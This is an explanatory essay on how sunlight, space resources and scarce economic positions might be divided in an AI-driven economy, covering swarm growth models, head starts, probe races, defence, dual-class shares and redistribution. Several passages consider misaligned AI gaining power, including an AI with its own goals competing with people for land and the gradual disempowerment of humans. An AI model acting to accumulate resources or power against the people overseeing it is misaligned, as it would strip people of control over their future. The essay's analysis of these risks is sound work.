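Less than a billionth of the Sun's light reaches Earth, and nobody owns the rest. That light, together with the metals in planets and asteroids, is the largest rival resource still unclaimed. The light is rival because whatever hits one collector can't reach another behind it. Any account of who would get these resources is speculative, because nobody has built a factory that copies itself or mined an asteroid for profit, and the figures all depend on assumptions about machines that don't exist.

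### Freezing a lead and enlarging it

Forethought considers a second way for one country to dominate the world economy, besides growing faster on Earth. The country could use a temporary lead in technology, wealth or military strength to take the solar system's unclaimed resources. This could work in two ways, which need different evidence.

The weaker claim assumes only that each country takes resources in proportion to its wealth. Suppose AI raises the United States to 90% of world output. Technology can't improve forever, so American growth would eventually slow and other countries would catch up, perhaps until the American share was back at 25%. But if the United States took 90% of the Sun's light while it was ahead, the others could copy every American machine and still be permanently limited to a tenth of the energy.

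Such a race preserves the shares that exist when it takes place, as the auction of the 1,000 sites does, so it is technically consistent with the strategy-stealing argument.

The stronger claim is that the race itself enlarges the lead, so a country with 60% of world output ends up with more than 90% of the solar system. Forethought finds this plausible but leaves it open. Other countries might see that they were about to lose everything and insist on their 40% while they could still enforce it. The leader might calm them by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty. The Outer Space Treaty forbids countries to appropriate space, but it has not stopped early users of orbits from gaining lasting priority.

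### How a swarm of collectors could grow

A Dyson swarm is many separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimates how quickly automated machines could build one by taking Mercury apart. The estimate starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. Armstrong has said that the world could manage this first step in about 15 years if everyone wanted to.

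At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a square kilometre receives about 9 gigawatts of sunlight. In the model, a third of this becomes useful power, and the machines use a tenth of that, 0.3 gigawatts, to launch material into space. Each kilogram needs about 9 megajoules to escape Mercury's gravity, so they launch 33 kilograms a second. Half of the material is suitable for collectors, which weigh 3.9 kilograms per square metre. Processing it and moving it into position takes five years.

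In five years, one square kilometre of collectors therefore launches enough material for about 670 more. If all of it were working by the end of those five years, six such cycles would multiply the area by

$$670^6 \approx 9 \times 10^{16}.$$

A complete swarm needs an area of $4.2 \times 10^{16}$ square kilometres. In Armstrong and Sandberg's simulation, construction takes 31 years and 85 days, and most of Mercury's mass leaves the planet in the last four years. The swarm's area doubles about 55 times, or once every seven months on average. The project would take about 276 years if the area doubled every five years, which is the processing time that some readers have mistaken for the doubling time.

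People now use about 20 terawatts of power. Even a thousandth of a swarm, at the same one-third efficiency, would supply about 6 billion times as much, or 730,000 times all the sunlight that reaches Earth.

The blogger thequantummilkman criticises this part of the paper in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, and heat does look like a serious problem. Removing Mercury in four years would mean launching about $2.6 \times 10^{15}$ kilograms a second. Even if the whole surface glowed at 1,500 kelvin, hot enough to melt most rock, it would radiate only about 8 kilojoules for each kilogram launched. That is less than a thousandth of the energy needed to lift the kilogram, and it is hard to imagine machinery that loses so little energy as heat.

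Unless the builders found another way to get rid of the heat, growth would become linear instead of exponential. A head start of a few years would then matter much less, as it did in the 1,000-site example when owners could claim only one site a month. Asteroids would be easier to cool because they are small and far apart. But the main asteroid belt has less than 1% of Mercury's mass, so the collectors would have to be far thinner.

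### What a head start would be worth

People who worry about power grabs in space have used a version of this model to compare early and late builders. In their version, a swarm grows about 80-fold in four years, or about threefold a year. If one company spent $500 million at the start, a competitor who began four years later would therefore have to spend $40 billion to catch up. They also describe a race in which the first builder has about five times as much energy as the second near the end. At the same growth rate, this corresponds to a head start of 18 months.

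The same growth rate gives a rough answer to Forethought's open question. Suppose each owner's first investment is proportional to its wealth, every swarm triples each year, and building stops when the collectors catch all the sunlight. An owner who begins with a fraction $w$ of the wealth and starts $d$ years before everyone else ends up with

$$\frac{3^d w}{3^d w + 1 - w}$$

of the light.

| Head start | Owner with 10% of the wealth | Owner with 50% | Owner with 60% |
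|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 50% | 60% |
| 6 months | 16% | 63% | 72% |
| 1 year | 25% | 75% | 82% |
| 2 years | 50% | 90% | 93% |
| 4 years | 90% | 99% | 99% |

If everyone starts together, nobody's share changes. A country with 60% of world output needs a head start of about 20 months to reach 90%, and a much poorer owner could do the same with a head start of four years. As in the 1,000-site example, this follows from fast growth towards a fixed limit and doesn't depend on any special feature of space.

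Unlike land, sunlight can be intercepted before it reaches an earlier owner, which could help latecomers. A collector nearer the Sun shades those behind it, and at half the distance it needs only a quarter of the area to catch the same light. A latecomer with collectors that tolerate more heat could therefore build inside an older swarm and take its light. The early owner could copy the better design and move inwards too, until the heat became too much for any material. It might also attack the newcomer's collectors before there were enough of them to block much light.

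### Would anyone get such a head start?

A first mover might gain time through secrecy, but even people who take the scenario seriously think secrecy would probably fail or last only a short time. The first mover could pass for an asteroid-mining company, work on the far side of the Sun, or use thin collectors that face Earth edge-on and are almost invisible to telescopes. But someone would first have to develop self-copying factories that work for years in deep space, which would probably take a research programme larger than Apollo. Hiding that many engineers and launches would be very hard.

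Others object that no one would delay expanding. The machines that build factories from asteroids would also build factories on Earth, so anyone who had them would already be expanding as fast as possible. If industry doubled every month, waiting a year would mean forgoing twelve doublings, which no competent government would accept. Faster growth makes each month of lead more valuable, but it also makes long leads less likely among parties with the same technology. However, a fivefold advantage takes only a little over two doublings, or just over two months at that rate, and a lawsuit or an election could easily delay a country that long.

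The race might also be over before it reached space. From today's 20 terawatts, energy use could double 13 times before it equalled all the sunlight that reaches Earth. If growth speeds up with size, a leading country might control nearly everything by then, and expanding into the solar system would only confirm its lead. But reaching the Sun's whole output would take another 31 doublings. If several countries were still competing after the first 13, a country that was behind on Earth could overtake the others by moving its industry into space first.

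### Racing to the stars

Energy from the Sun could launch probes to other stars, and for these the case for winner-takes-all is stronger. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, considers two groups that start at the same time and place with the same mature technology. If a group makes a fraction $f$ of its material into probes and converts the rest perfectly into energy to launch them, the probes travel at

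$$v = c\sqrt{1 - f^2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light.

Suppose one group has 60 units of material and the other has 40, and each turns 20 units into identical probes for the same list of stars. The richer group's probes travel at 94% of the speed of light and the poorer group's at 87%. At a star 200 light-years away, the richer group arrives 19 years earlier. It also arrives first at every other star on the list, so it wins all of them with 60% of the material.

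The poorer group can try to send fewer and faster probes, but the richer group can do the same if it finds out. In another of Sandberg's examples, the richer group leaves immediately for a star 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. The poorer group would need 361 years if it also left immediately, but it first collects material from nearby stars and arrives after 214 years. It wins only because the richer group made the mistake of not collecting nearby material too. Copying the poorer group's strategy would have restored the richer group's advantage.

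The strategy-stealing argument implies nearly the opposite for a minority. A 99% majority that pools its resources would win every star. But if that majority were 99 separate owners, two of them could merge and beat each of the others.

Dust probably sets a practical limit on a probe's speed, because at high speed even a small grain can destroy the probe. Once both groups can reach that limit, extra energy no longer makes a probe arrive earlier, so the poorer group again has a chance of arriving first. Each group might then send large numbers of probes, hoping that one of them gets through first.

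### Burning resources to go faster

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) describes how such a race could waste most of what the parties are racing for. Colonists travel from one "oasis", such as a star, to the next. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so the first to arrive keeps it. After many generations, the colonists at the front are descended from those who moved fastest. They put nearly everything they have into launching more ships, and on average only one ship from each oasis survives to start another colony.

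Like the fight over the permit, this race is not unit-sum, and owners who want to use what they win would all prefer an agreement to go slower. Hanson (2008) writes that the colonists' behaviour depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

The waste may also be small without an agreement. Hanson's selection process requires many short hops, but Armstrong and Sandberg think probes could go directly to distant galaxies. They calculate that, with fusion rockets and a payload of 30 grams, six hours of the Sun's output could send two probes to each of 760 million galaxies. A 500-tonne payload would take 11,400 years of sunlight, which is still short on this timescale. Two or three generations of probes would be enough to settle every reachable star, so selection would have little time to act.

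Carlsmith describes a "locust", an opponent that wants only to expand and consume as fast as it can. When it reaches a galaxy, it burns the whole thing to reach the next one perhaps 1% sooner. An owner who wants to use galaxies can't copy this strategy without burning the galaxies it wanted to use, and no agreement is possible because the locust has no wish to slow down.

In a simple model, two owners each hold half of one galaxy and compete for a second galaxy. Each can burn part of its half, and they divide the second galaxy in proportion to what they burn. The first owner values both galaxies equally. If the second owner is a locust, it burns its entire half.

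| What happens | First owner burns | First owner ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary owners agree to burn nothing | 0 | 1.00 galaxies |
| Two ordinary owners race | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| The first owner makes its best reply to a locust | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| The first owner copies the locust | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With the best reply, the first owner gets only 29% of the second galaxy. Copying the locust raises that share to half but leaves the owner with less overall.

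Locusts would have a much smaller advantage if burning more material added little speed. According to Sandberg's formula, a group that burns 90% of its material reaches 99.5% of the speed of light, and one that burns 99% reaches 99.995%. Over a billion light-years, the second group arrives 5 million years earlier, which is enough to matter if the first to arrive keeps the galaxy. If dust limits both groups to 99% of the speed of light, they arrive together despite the extra burning.

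An ordinary owner can also race first and use the galaxies afterwards. Instructions to build something pleasant at the end would add almost no weight to a probe. If they slowed it by a trillionth, it would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind over a journey of 10 billion light-years. The race ends because the expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach. A patient owner can therefore copy nearly all of a locust's plan, except for burning galaxies the owner wants to keep.

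Carlsmith admits that locusts are a hand-picked edge case and that choosing an opponent from all possible values is slightly cheating. A more moderate growth maximizer would have a smaller advantage of the same kind. Carlsmith proposes preventing locust-like owners from arising or growing powerful, but this would require central control that could itself become tyrannical. Whether that risk is worth taking depends partly on how well other owners can defend what they already have.

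### Defence protects whoever is there first

Millidge (2025) imagines a war between equally advanced civilisations in our galaxy and Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away. A laser could destroy almost anything it hit. But the attackers would see their targets as they were 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive, by which time a careful defender would have moved.

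A fast projectile could steer towards its target, but at 90% of the speed of light it would arrive about 280,000 years after the light from its launch. The defenders would only have to nudge it off course. An invasion fleet would have to carry fuel to slow down, and its engines would be visible for thousands of years. Millidge therefore thinks defenders would have a large advantage in a conflict between galaxies, especially if they had prepared.

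Suppose an attacker has to spend $k$ times as much as the defender. An owner with a share $s$ of all resources can then hold out against everyone else combined if

$$s \ge \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

An owner needs about 17% of the total with $k = 5$, and less than 5% with $k = 20$. Owners who already have a reasonable share can therefore use most of it however they like, even with locusts nearby. Sandberg adds that a defender could threaten to destroy its resources before an invader took them, which would deter invaders who wanted to use them.

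This protects well against waste and conquest, but it also makes the first division permanent. An owner with 90% is even harder to dislodge than one with 10%, and anyone who arrives after the last galaxy has been claimed gets nothing. Millidge therefore thinks civilisations should settle early to secure a larger share. Wiblin (2026), presenting this analysis in a podcast, says the next few centuries could permanently decide how much of the cosmos belongs to life from Earth.

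Carlsmith is surprised by how confident some people are that space warfare favours the defender. A commenter on the talk put the chance at about 80% and guessed that letting locusts compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's value. The 20% estimate covers worlds where defence fails, but leaves out what slower owners lose when defence works and the locusts arrive first.

Defence would probably be weaker inside the solar system, where the first large contest would happen. Millidge thinks the defender's advantage shrinks over shorter distances, and light crosses Mercury's orbit in about six minutes. Thin collectors on predictable paths would be easy targets for a laser, so an early builder with five times as much energy might be able to destroy a latecomer's swarm. In that case, a small owner's share of sunlight would be less secure than its share of distant galaxies.

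### When waiting is cheap

Christiano remarks that faster settlement would shift the schedule by only decades, which suggests that there is no need to hurry. That is right about the total volume that can be reached. Sandberg puts the edge of the reachable universe about 15 billion light-years away. If everyone waited 30 years, that distance would shrink by 30 light-years, and about six billionths of the reachable volume would be lost.

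Waiting to leave the solar system can even be an advantage. Over a billion light-years, a probe that is faster by one part in a billion makes up for launching a year later. Hanson's model also implies that, under certain conditions, colonists should stay at home until growth there slows down. An owner who delays leaving for these reasons can still collect as much sunlight as possible in the meantime.

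The division of resources is much more sensitive to delay. If human-centred owners took 30 years to reflect and a growth maximizer started immediately, the maximizer would have almost finished its swarm before the owners began, on Armstrong and Sandberg's timetable. The owners could take those 30 years without falling behind if everyone agreed to start on the same date and could check that nobody had started early. Reserving a share of the sunlight for the owners would also work, provided that the growth maximizer could not take it.

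## Savers whose AI agents faithfully obey them

Most people will never build a data centre or launch a satellite, but they can own part of a company that does. Any number of people can own shares in a company, even when it is the only one that can use the best site. If a data centre is worth $1 billion, a million savers can each hold $1,000 of it and collect a millionth of the profits.

Diversified ownership is probably the strongest reply to the problem of scarce positions. A saver who owns the same small fraction of every site, chip factory and rocket company receives that fraction of the total income from these assets, however it divides between land and machines.

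SpaceX, for example, owns Colossus 2 and about two-thirds of the working satellites in low orbit. In June 2026 it offered shares to the public at $135 each, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). A saver could buy a tiny part of both positions with a single share, and a faithful AI agent could manage thousands of such holdings for almost nothing.

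Savers with obedient AI agents keep their share of the world's wealth only if they reinvest as much as other owners and can buy into everything that grows quickly. Governments also have to keep honouring savers' claims.

### The dispute over gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose most of their influence without anyone seizing power. Societies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because firms need workers and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does this work more cheaply, both kinds of influence weaken. The loss could be relative, with people getting richer while their share shrinks, or absolute, with people unable to get what they need to live.

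When the paper appeared in early 2025, a critic responded with a version of the strategy-stealing argument. People own capital, and cheap AI could represent each of them faithfully and in detail, so those who want to save rather than consume should, on average, keep their initial share of influence, even without coordinating. A co-author replied that races to the bottom may still be hard to avoid because competition happens on so many levels. The co-author saw the difficulty of coordination as the main question. If coordinating was very hard, people might foresee a bad outcome and still fail to avoid it.

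In the critic's extreme example of such a race, industry powered by nuclear fusion might heat the Earth until the oceans boiled, and owners who refused to take part could fall behind. The critic thought that protecting people through this period would take fairly few resources, and that boiling the oceans would speed up growth by much less than a year if industry could soon move into space.

But even a few months could change shares considerably. In the earlier model of solar collectors, a six-month head start raises an owner's share from 50% to 63%. The critic accepted that such one-time shifts could happen and that wealth might end up extremely unequal, but did not expect people as a whole to lose control.

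*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a similar objection. If AI replaces human workers, wages disappear, but the income goes to the people who own the machines. Competition doesn't obviously change this, because an owner can let an AI run a business unsupervised and still keep the profits. If AIs did earn wages, firms could quickly make more AIs, which would push those wages down to the cost of running an AI. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people.

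According to the essay, power could become very concentrated among people, but the few dozen who run the leading governments and AI companies probably wouldn't lose theirs, since they could ask truthful AIs for a warning and would have few others to negotiate with. The essay includes a guess that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

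This is a good answer to the claim that humanity as a whole must lose its share, but it offers little to people who own nothing, because even a faithful agent has nothing to invest for them. According to Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century*, about 25% of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

### How consumption reduces a share

Suppose two owners start with $100,000 each and both earn 30% a year. One reinvests everything. The other consumes a tenth of each year's return and reinvests the rest, so its wealth grows by 27% a year. After $t$ years the consumer's share of their joint wealth is

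$$\frac{1.27^t}{1.27^t + 1.30^t}.$$

| Year | Reinvesting owner | Consuming owner | Consuming owner's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | 50% |
| 5 | $371,000 | $330,000 | 47% |
| 10 | $1.38 million | $1.09 million | 44% |
| 15 | $5.12 million | $3.61 million | 41% |
| 20 | $19.0 million | $11.9 million | 39% |

Nothing in this example is scarce. Both owners can buy the same investments at the same price and earn the same return on each dollar. The consumer could have kept half by copying the other owner, but preferred to spend some of the money, about $281,000 in the twentieth year alone. Carlsmith's locusts are the extreme case of an opponent with no desire to spend.

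The consumer's share keeps falling because its spending grows with its wealth. If it spent $3,000 every year, as it did in the first, its share would level off at about 47%. An owner whose needs stop growing can therefore give up a small part of its share once and keep the rest.

Small savers fare worse because they have to spend a larger share of their wealth. Someone who needs $20,000 a year and has no other income must start with at least $66,667 to live off a 30% return. With $100,000, they would eventually have a third as much as an owner who started with the same amount and spent nothing. With $50,000, they would run out of money in the sixth year.

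Attitudes to risk also matter. For example, an investment might be equally likely to double or halve in value each year. Over 50 years, half of them good, an owner who puts a tenth of their wealth into it each year and holds the rest in cash ends up with three times their original wealth. An owner who puts in half each year ends up with 19 times their original wealth, and one who puts in everything ends up with what they started with. Investing half follows the Kelly rule, a formula for making wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. Trammell and Patel argue that, if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, owners who invest in roughly this way will almost certainly end up owning nearly everything.

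A faithful agent might therefore lose its owner's share by doing what the owner wants. Somebody who can't bear to lose half their savings will tell the agent to be careful. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also imagines people who distrust AI deploying less of it and starting fewer AI companies, so that control passes to people with fewer doubts. In both cases anyone could copy the better plan, but some owners have good reasons not to.

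All this assumes that returns stay high and wages disappear. Albrecht doubts that wages would disappear completely, because that would require machines to replace workers perfectly or capital to keep accumulating forever without its return falling too far. Rapid progress also makes old machines obsolete. If a chip loses 30% of its value each year, it has to earn 60% of its price for the owner to make the 30% in the example. In Albrecht's middle scenario, capital's share of income rises to perhaps 50% or 70% and then settles. People without wealth could still save from their wages, so their share of wealth could rise from zero.

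### Investments closed to small savers

The consuming owner lost ground even though both owners earned the same return. Many savers will also earn a lower return, because some of the fastest-growing companies don't sell shares to the public. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% recently. They attribute this mainly to the growing importance of secret technology, which is hard for outsiders to value and may lose value if the company describes it. Small investors can't send experts to examine the technology, as large investors can.

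Suppose private firms make up 19% of all capital and return 50% a year, while everything else returns 25%. The average return is then about 30%. If new private firms keep replacing those that go public, a saver who can buy only public shares has 69% of their original share of total wealth after ten years and 47% after twenty. This saver's share falls faster than that of the consumer in the earlier example, even though the saver consumes nothing.

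The real gap may be smaller, because public companies such as Microsoft own parts of private ones such as OpenAI. AI could also make it easier to value secret technology or to pool the savings of millions of people. But companies go public mainly to reach more investors, and they have less reason to do so if a few people own almost all the money.

*Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* goes further and argues that nobody can really buy a share of the whole economy. In an economic revolution, most of the growth comes from new firms that no index yet includes. Some of them need little outside money, so investors never get a large stake. An early factory owner might borrow enough to build one factory and use its profits to build the next. During the internet boom, founders kept large parts of their companies because they too needed little outside money.

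A commenter on the essay replied that AI could remove this difficulty if it reliably did what its owners wanted. If aristocrats had owned a certain percentage of capital at the start of the industrial revolution, and the same percentage of industrialists and workers had been devoted to making them richer, the aristocrats would have kept up. Savers' agents could likewise start new companies. This seems right for savers who can afford to start a company or can pool their money with others, but it doesn't help them invest in an existing company that wants no more investors.

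Some land is also not for sale at any price, and governments hold much of the rest, along with radio frequencies and rights to orbits. Citizens can't put shares of a national forest into their pension funds. If the government leases the forest to a solar company, citizens benefit only if the government spends the rent on something useful to them.

### Shares that carry income but little control

The SpaceX listing let ordinary savers buy part of the company but gave them little say in running it. The public bought Class A shares, while Elon Musk controls the Class B shares, which carry more votes. Fortune (2026) put his voting power after the offering at about 82.4%, enough to elect or remove most of the board. Another Fortune (2026) report explained that only a vote of the Class B shares can remove him as chief executive or chairman, so he would have to vote for his own removal.

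Pension funds that objected to the plan in May put Musk's share of the equity at 42%. If that is still about right, the other owners have 58% of the equity but 17.6% of the votes, so they can't outvote Musk even together. Each 1% of the company they own carries an average of 0.3% of the votes. The investors' association CII (2026) warned SpaceX that buyers of Class A shares would have "little or no voice" even as their economic stake grew.

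In *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, Tian and Jeffrey Sonnenfeld (2026) defend such arrangements. The classic worry about modern companies was that, with millions of scattered shareholders, power would fall to a hired manager with no stake in the business. A founder who owns a large part of the company and controls the votes avoids that problem. Berkshire Hathaway and Alphabet have similar structures, and their shareholders have done very well.

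Savers who only want income may therefore lose nothing by giving up their votes. But the strategy-stealing assumption is about flexible influence, which includes power as well as money. A million shareholders can divide SpaceX's profits, but they can't divide a decision about whether to rent Colossus 2's chips to Anthropic or which countries Starlink serves during a war. Musk controls the board that makes those decisions.

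Votes can also be concentrated without special shares. Phenomenal World reports that in September 2025, State Street, Vanguard and BlackRock together held about 31% of the aerospace company Lockheed Martin. These firms manage money for other people and usually vote on their behalf. An AI agent could help by reading every proposal for every company in a saver's portfolio and telling the fund how the saver wants to vote, which few people have time to do themselves for a $1,000 holding.

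### Whether property rights last

A share certificate is useful only if a court will enforce it, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments may have less reason to protect ordinary people they no longer need as taxpayers or soldiers.

Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive this. In their view, power may come from the ability to do damage as well as from being needed for production, and AI might spread that ability widely, for example by making biological weapons easier to build. They hope people could keep enough power to demand a say, but not enough to devastate the world.

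Relying on this threat to protect pensions is rather alarming. In a comment on their essay, one *Gradual Disempowerment* author points out that biological weapons kill people but not machines, so they threaten a government less as it depends more on machines. If the threat did work, a government would have good reason to keep fewer people or watch them more closely. Human soldiers and officials can also protect people today by refusing orders, but this protection would weaken if AI took over their jobs.

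Wealthy people may not be safe either. Land reform and revolutions took away many aristocrats' estates during industrialisation. Spreading shares widely gives more people a reason to defend property rights, but this protects owners only while those people have some power over the government.

### What people already own and govern

Scarcity might also protect people from an AI with its own goals. The AI would face the same disadvantage as the latecomers in the earlier examples, because people and governments already hold most of the land. Governments also decide who may build a power plant, connect to the grid or launch a satellite. Even if the AI copied every human method, it would still have to rent a site from a human landowner, who would collect the extra income that the AI's inventions made possible.

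Land gives only modest protection now. Trammell and Patel put natural resources' share of world income at about 5% and think it could stay low for a long time. They expect it to approach 100% only if robot factories and solar panels eventually fill the world. People who kept the land but lost everything else would therefore get about 5% of world income at first and perhaps most of it much later, provided they didn't sell in the meantime.

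Many families also own the wrong kind of land. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in real estate, usually a home, and most of a home's value comes from the building and the people nearby, neither of which robot factories need. For $411,000, the price of the median American house, a family could buy about 447 acres of Montana pasture, enough for roughly 64 megawatts of solar panels at the density used earlier. Selling a home to do this would be strange today, but ordinary savers can still afford land that might become scarce.

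The European aristocracy is a discouraging precedent. Before the industrial revolution, aristocrats owned most of the land and controlled politics in most countries. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* points out that within 100 to 200 years they had lost most or all of their influence, in some countries without violence. The new wealth came from factories and railways, and owning farmland was not enough to get a large part of it. Some readers object that the heirs of the nobility are still rich on average. Both can be true, since a family can stay rich while its share of national wealth falls to almost nothing.

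Authority over law is more useful than land because it also covers businesses that need very little land. A government can tax a data centre on a tiny plot as easily as a farm, or refuse it electricity. But the people who own property don't always hold this authority. People with no property can still vote in a democracy, and a dictator may be able to take a billionaire's fortune at any time.

### Taxes, auctions and public ownership

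Christiano notes that a majority can stop a minority without copying it. If a growth maximizer gains by never spending anything, everyone else could pass a law instead of giving up spending too. Trammell and Patel suggest requiring people to spend a minimum part of their wealth each year, as American foundations already must. In the two-owner example, requiring everyone to consume at least 3% of their wealth each year would keep both owners at 50%. Defining consumption is difficult, because a clever owner could "spend" the money on research that brings in more money later.

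A tax could achieve something similar. Suppose the government takes a small part of both owners' wealth each year and divides the proceeds equally between them. If neither changes how much they save, the consumer's share settles at the following levels.

| Annual tax on wealth | Consuming owner's share in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 2% | 27% |
| 5% | 39% |

In practice people would change their behaviour. Trammell and Patel favour a high and progressive tax on capital, but accept that it would discourage saving and slow growth. Owners could also move their money abroad. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and puts all new investment into the one with lower taxes. With returns of 5% a year, that country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about a decade. With the 30% returns in the example, it would take about a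 year and a half.

Countries would therefore have to agree on the tax, and a country could gain enormously by breaking the agreement. If it attracted most of the world's capital, it might grow too powerful for the others to punish. Factories in space or international waters might escape national taxes.

Albrecht objects that a capital tax would also hurt workers for as long as the economy needs them, because less investment would leave them with fewer machines to work with and lower wages. The two sides are partly describing different periods. Albrecht's objection applies before full automation, while Trammell and Patel's proposal is mainly for a world where wages are a negligible part of income. A government that wanted both growth and equality would have to judge which period it was in.

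Land taxes avoid much of this trouble, since an owner can't move a field to another country and a tax doesn't make the field smaller. But they can't raise more than the land earns. Natural resources now earn 5% of all income, so if governments took all of that and shared it equally, each person would get 5% of average income. That is very little compared with what the owners of machines would have, though after a hundredfold rise in average income it would be five times today's average. The tax could raise more if land's share of income rose, so it would work best when scarcity mattered most. The government would still have to separate the value of a field from that of its irrigation system.

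Governments could also auction leases that expire. They would then collect the premium for the best site and could divide it among their citizens. Latecomers would get another chance when the lease ends, unlike after a permanent sale. For space, some people propose distributing a tenth of the resources now, another tenth in a century and more after that.

Public ownership would take this further. Trammell and Patel imagine a state that owns all the capital and pays everyone an income, while AI entrepreneurs compete to run the businesses. This would give every citizen a claim on positions that no small saver could buy. But it would also give the state control of every factory and power station, and an official who controlled the state's shares would have far more power than Musk has at SpaceX. Trammell and Patel prefer to redistribute capital, partly because that spreads power as well as income.

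Giving people their own shares spreads power only if they keep them. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled much of the industry. A ban on selling would have prevented those sales, but it would also have stopped a family from selling its shares to buy food.
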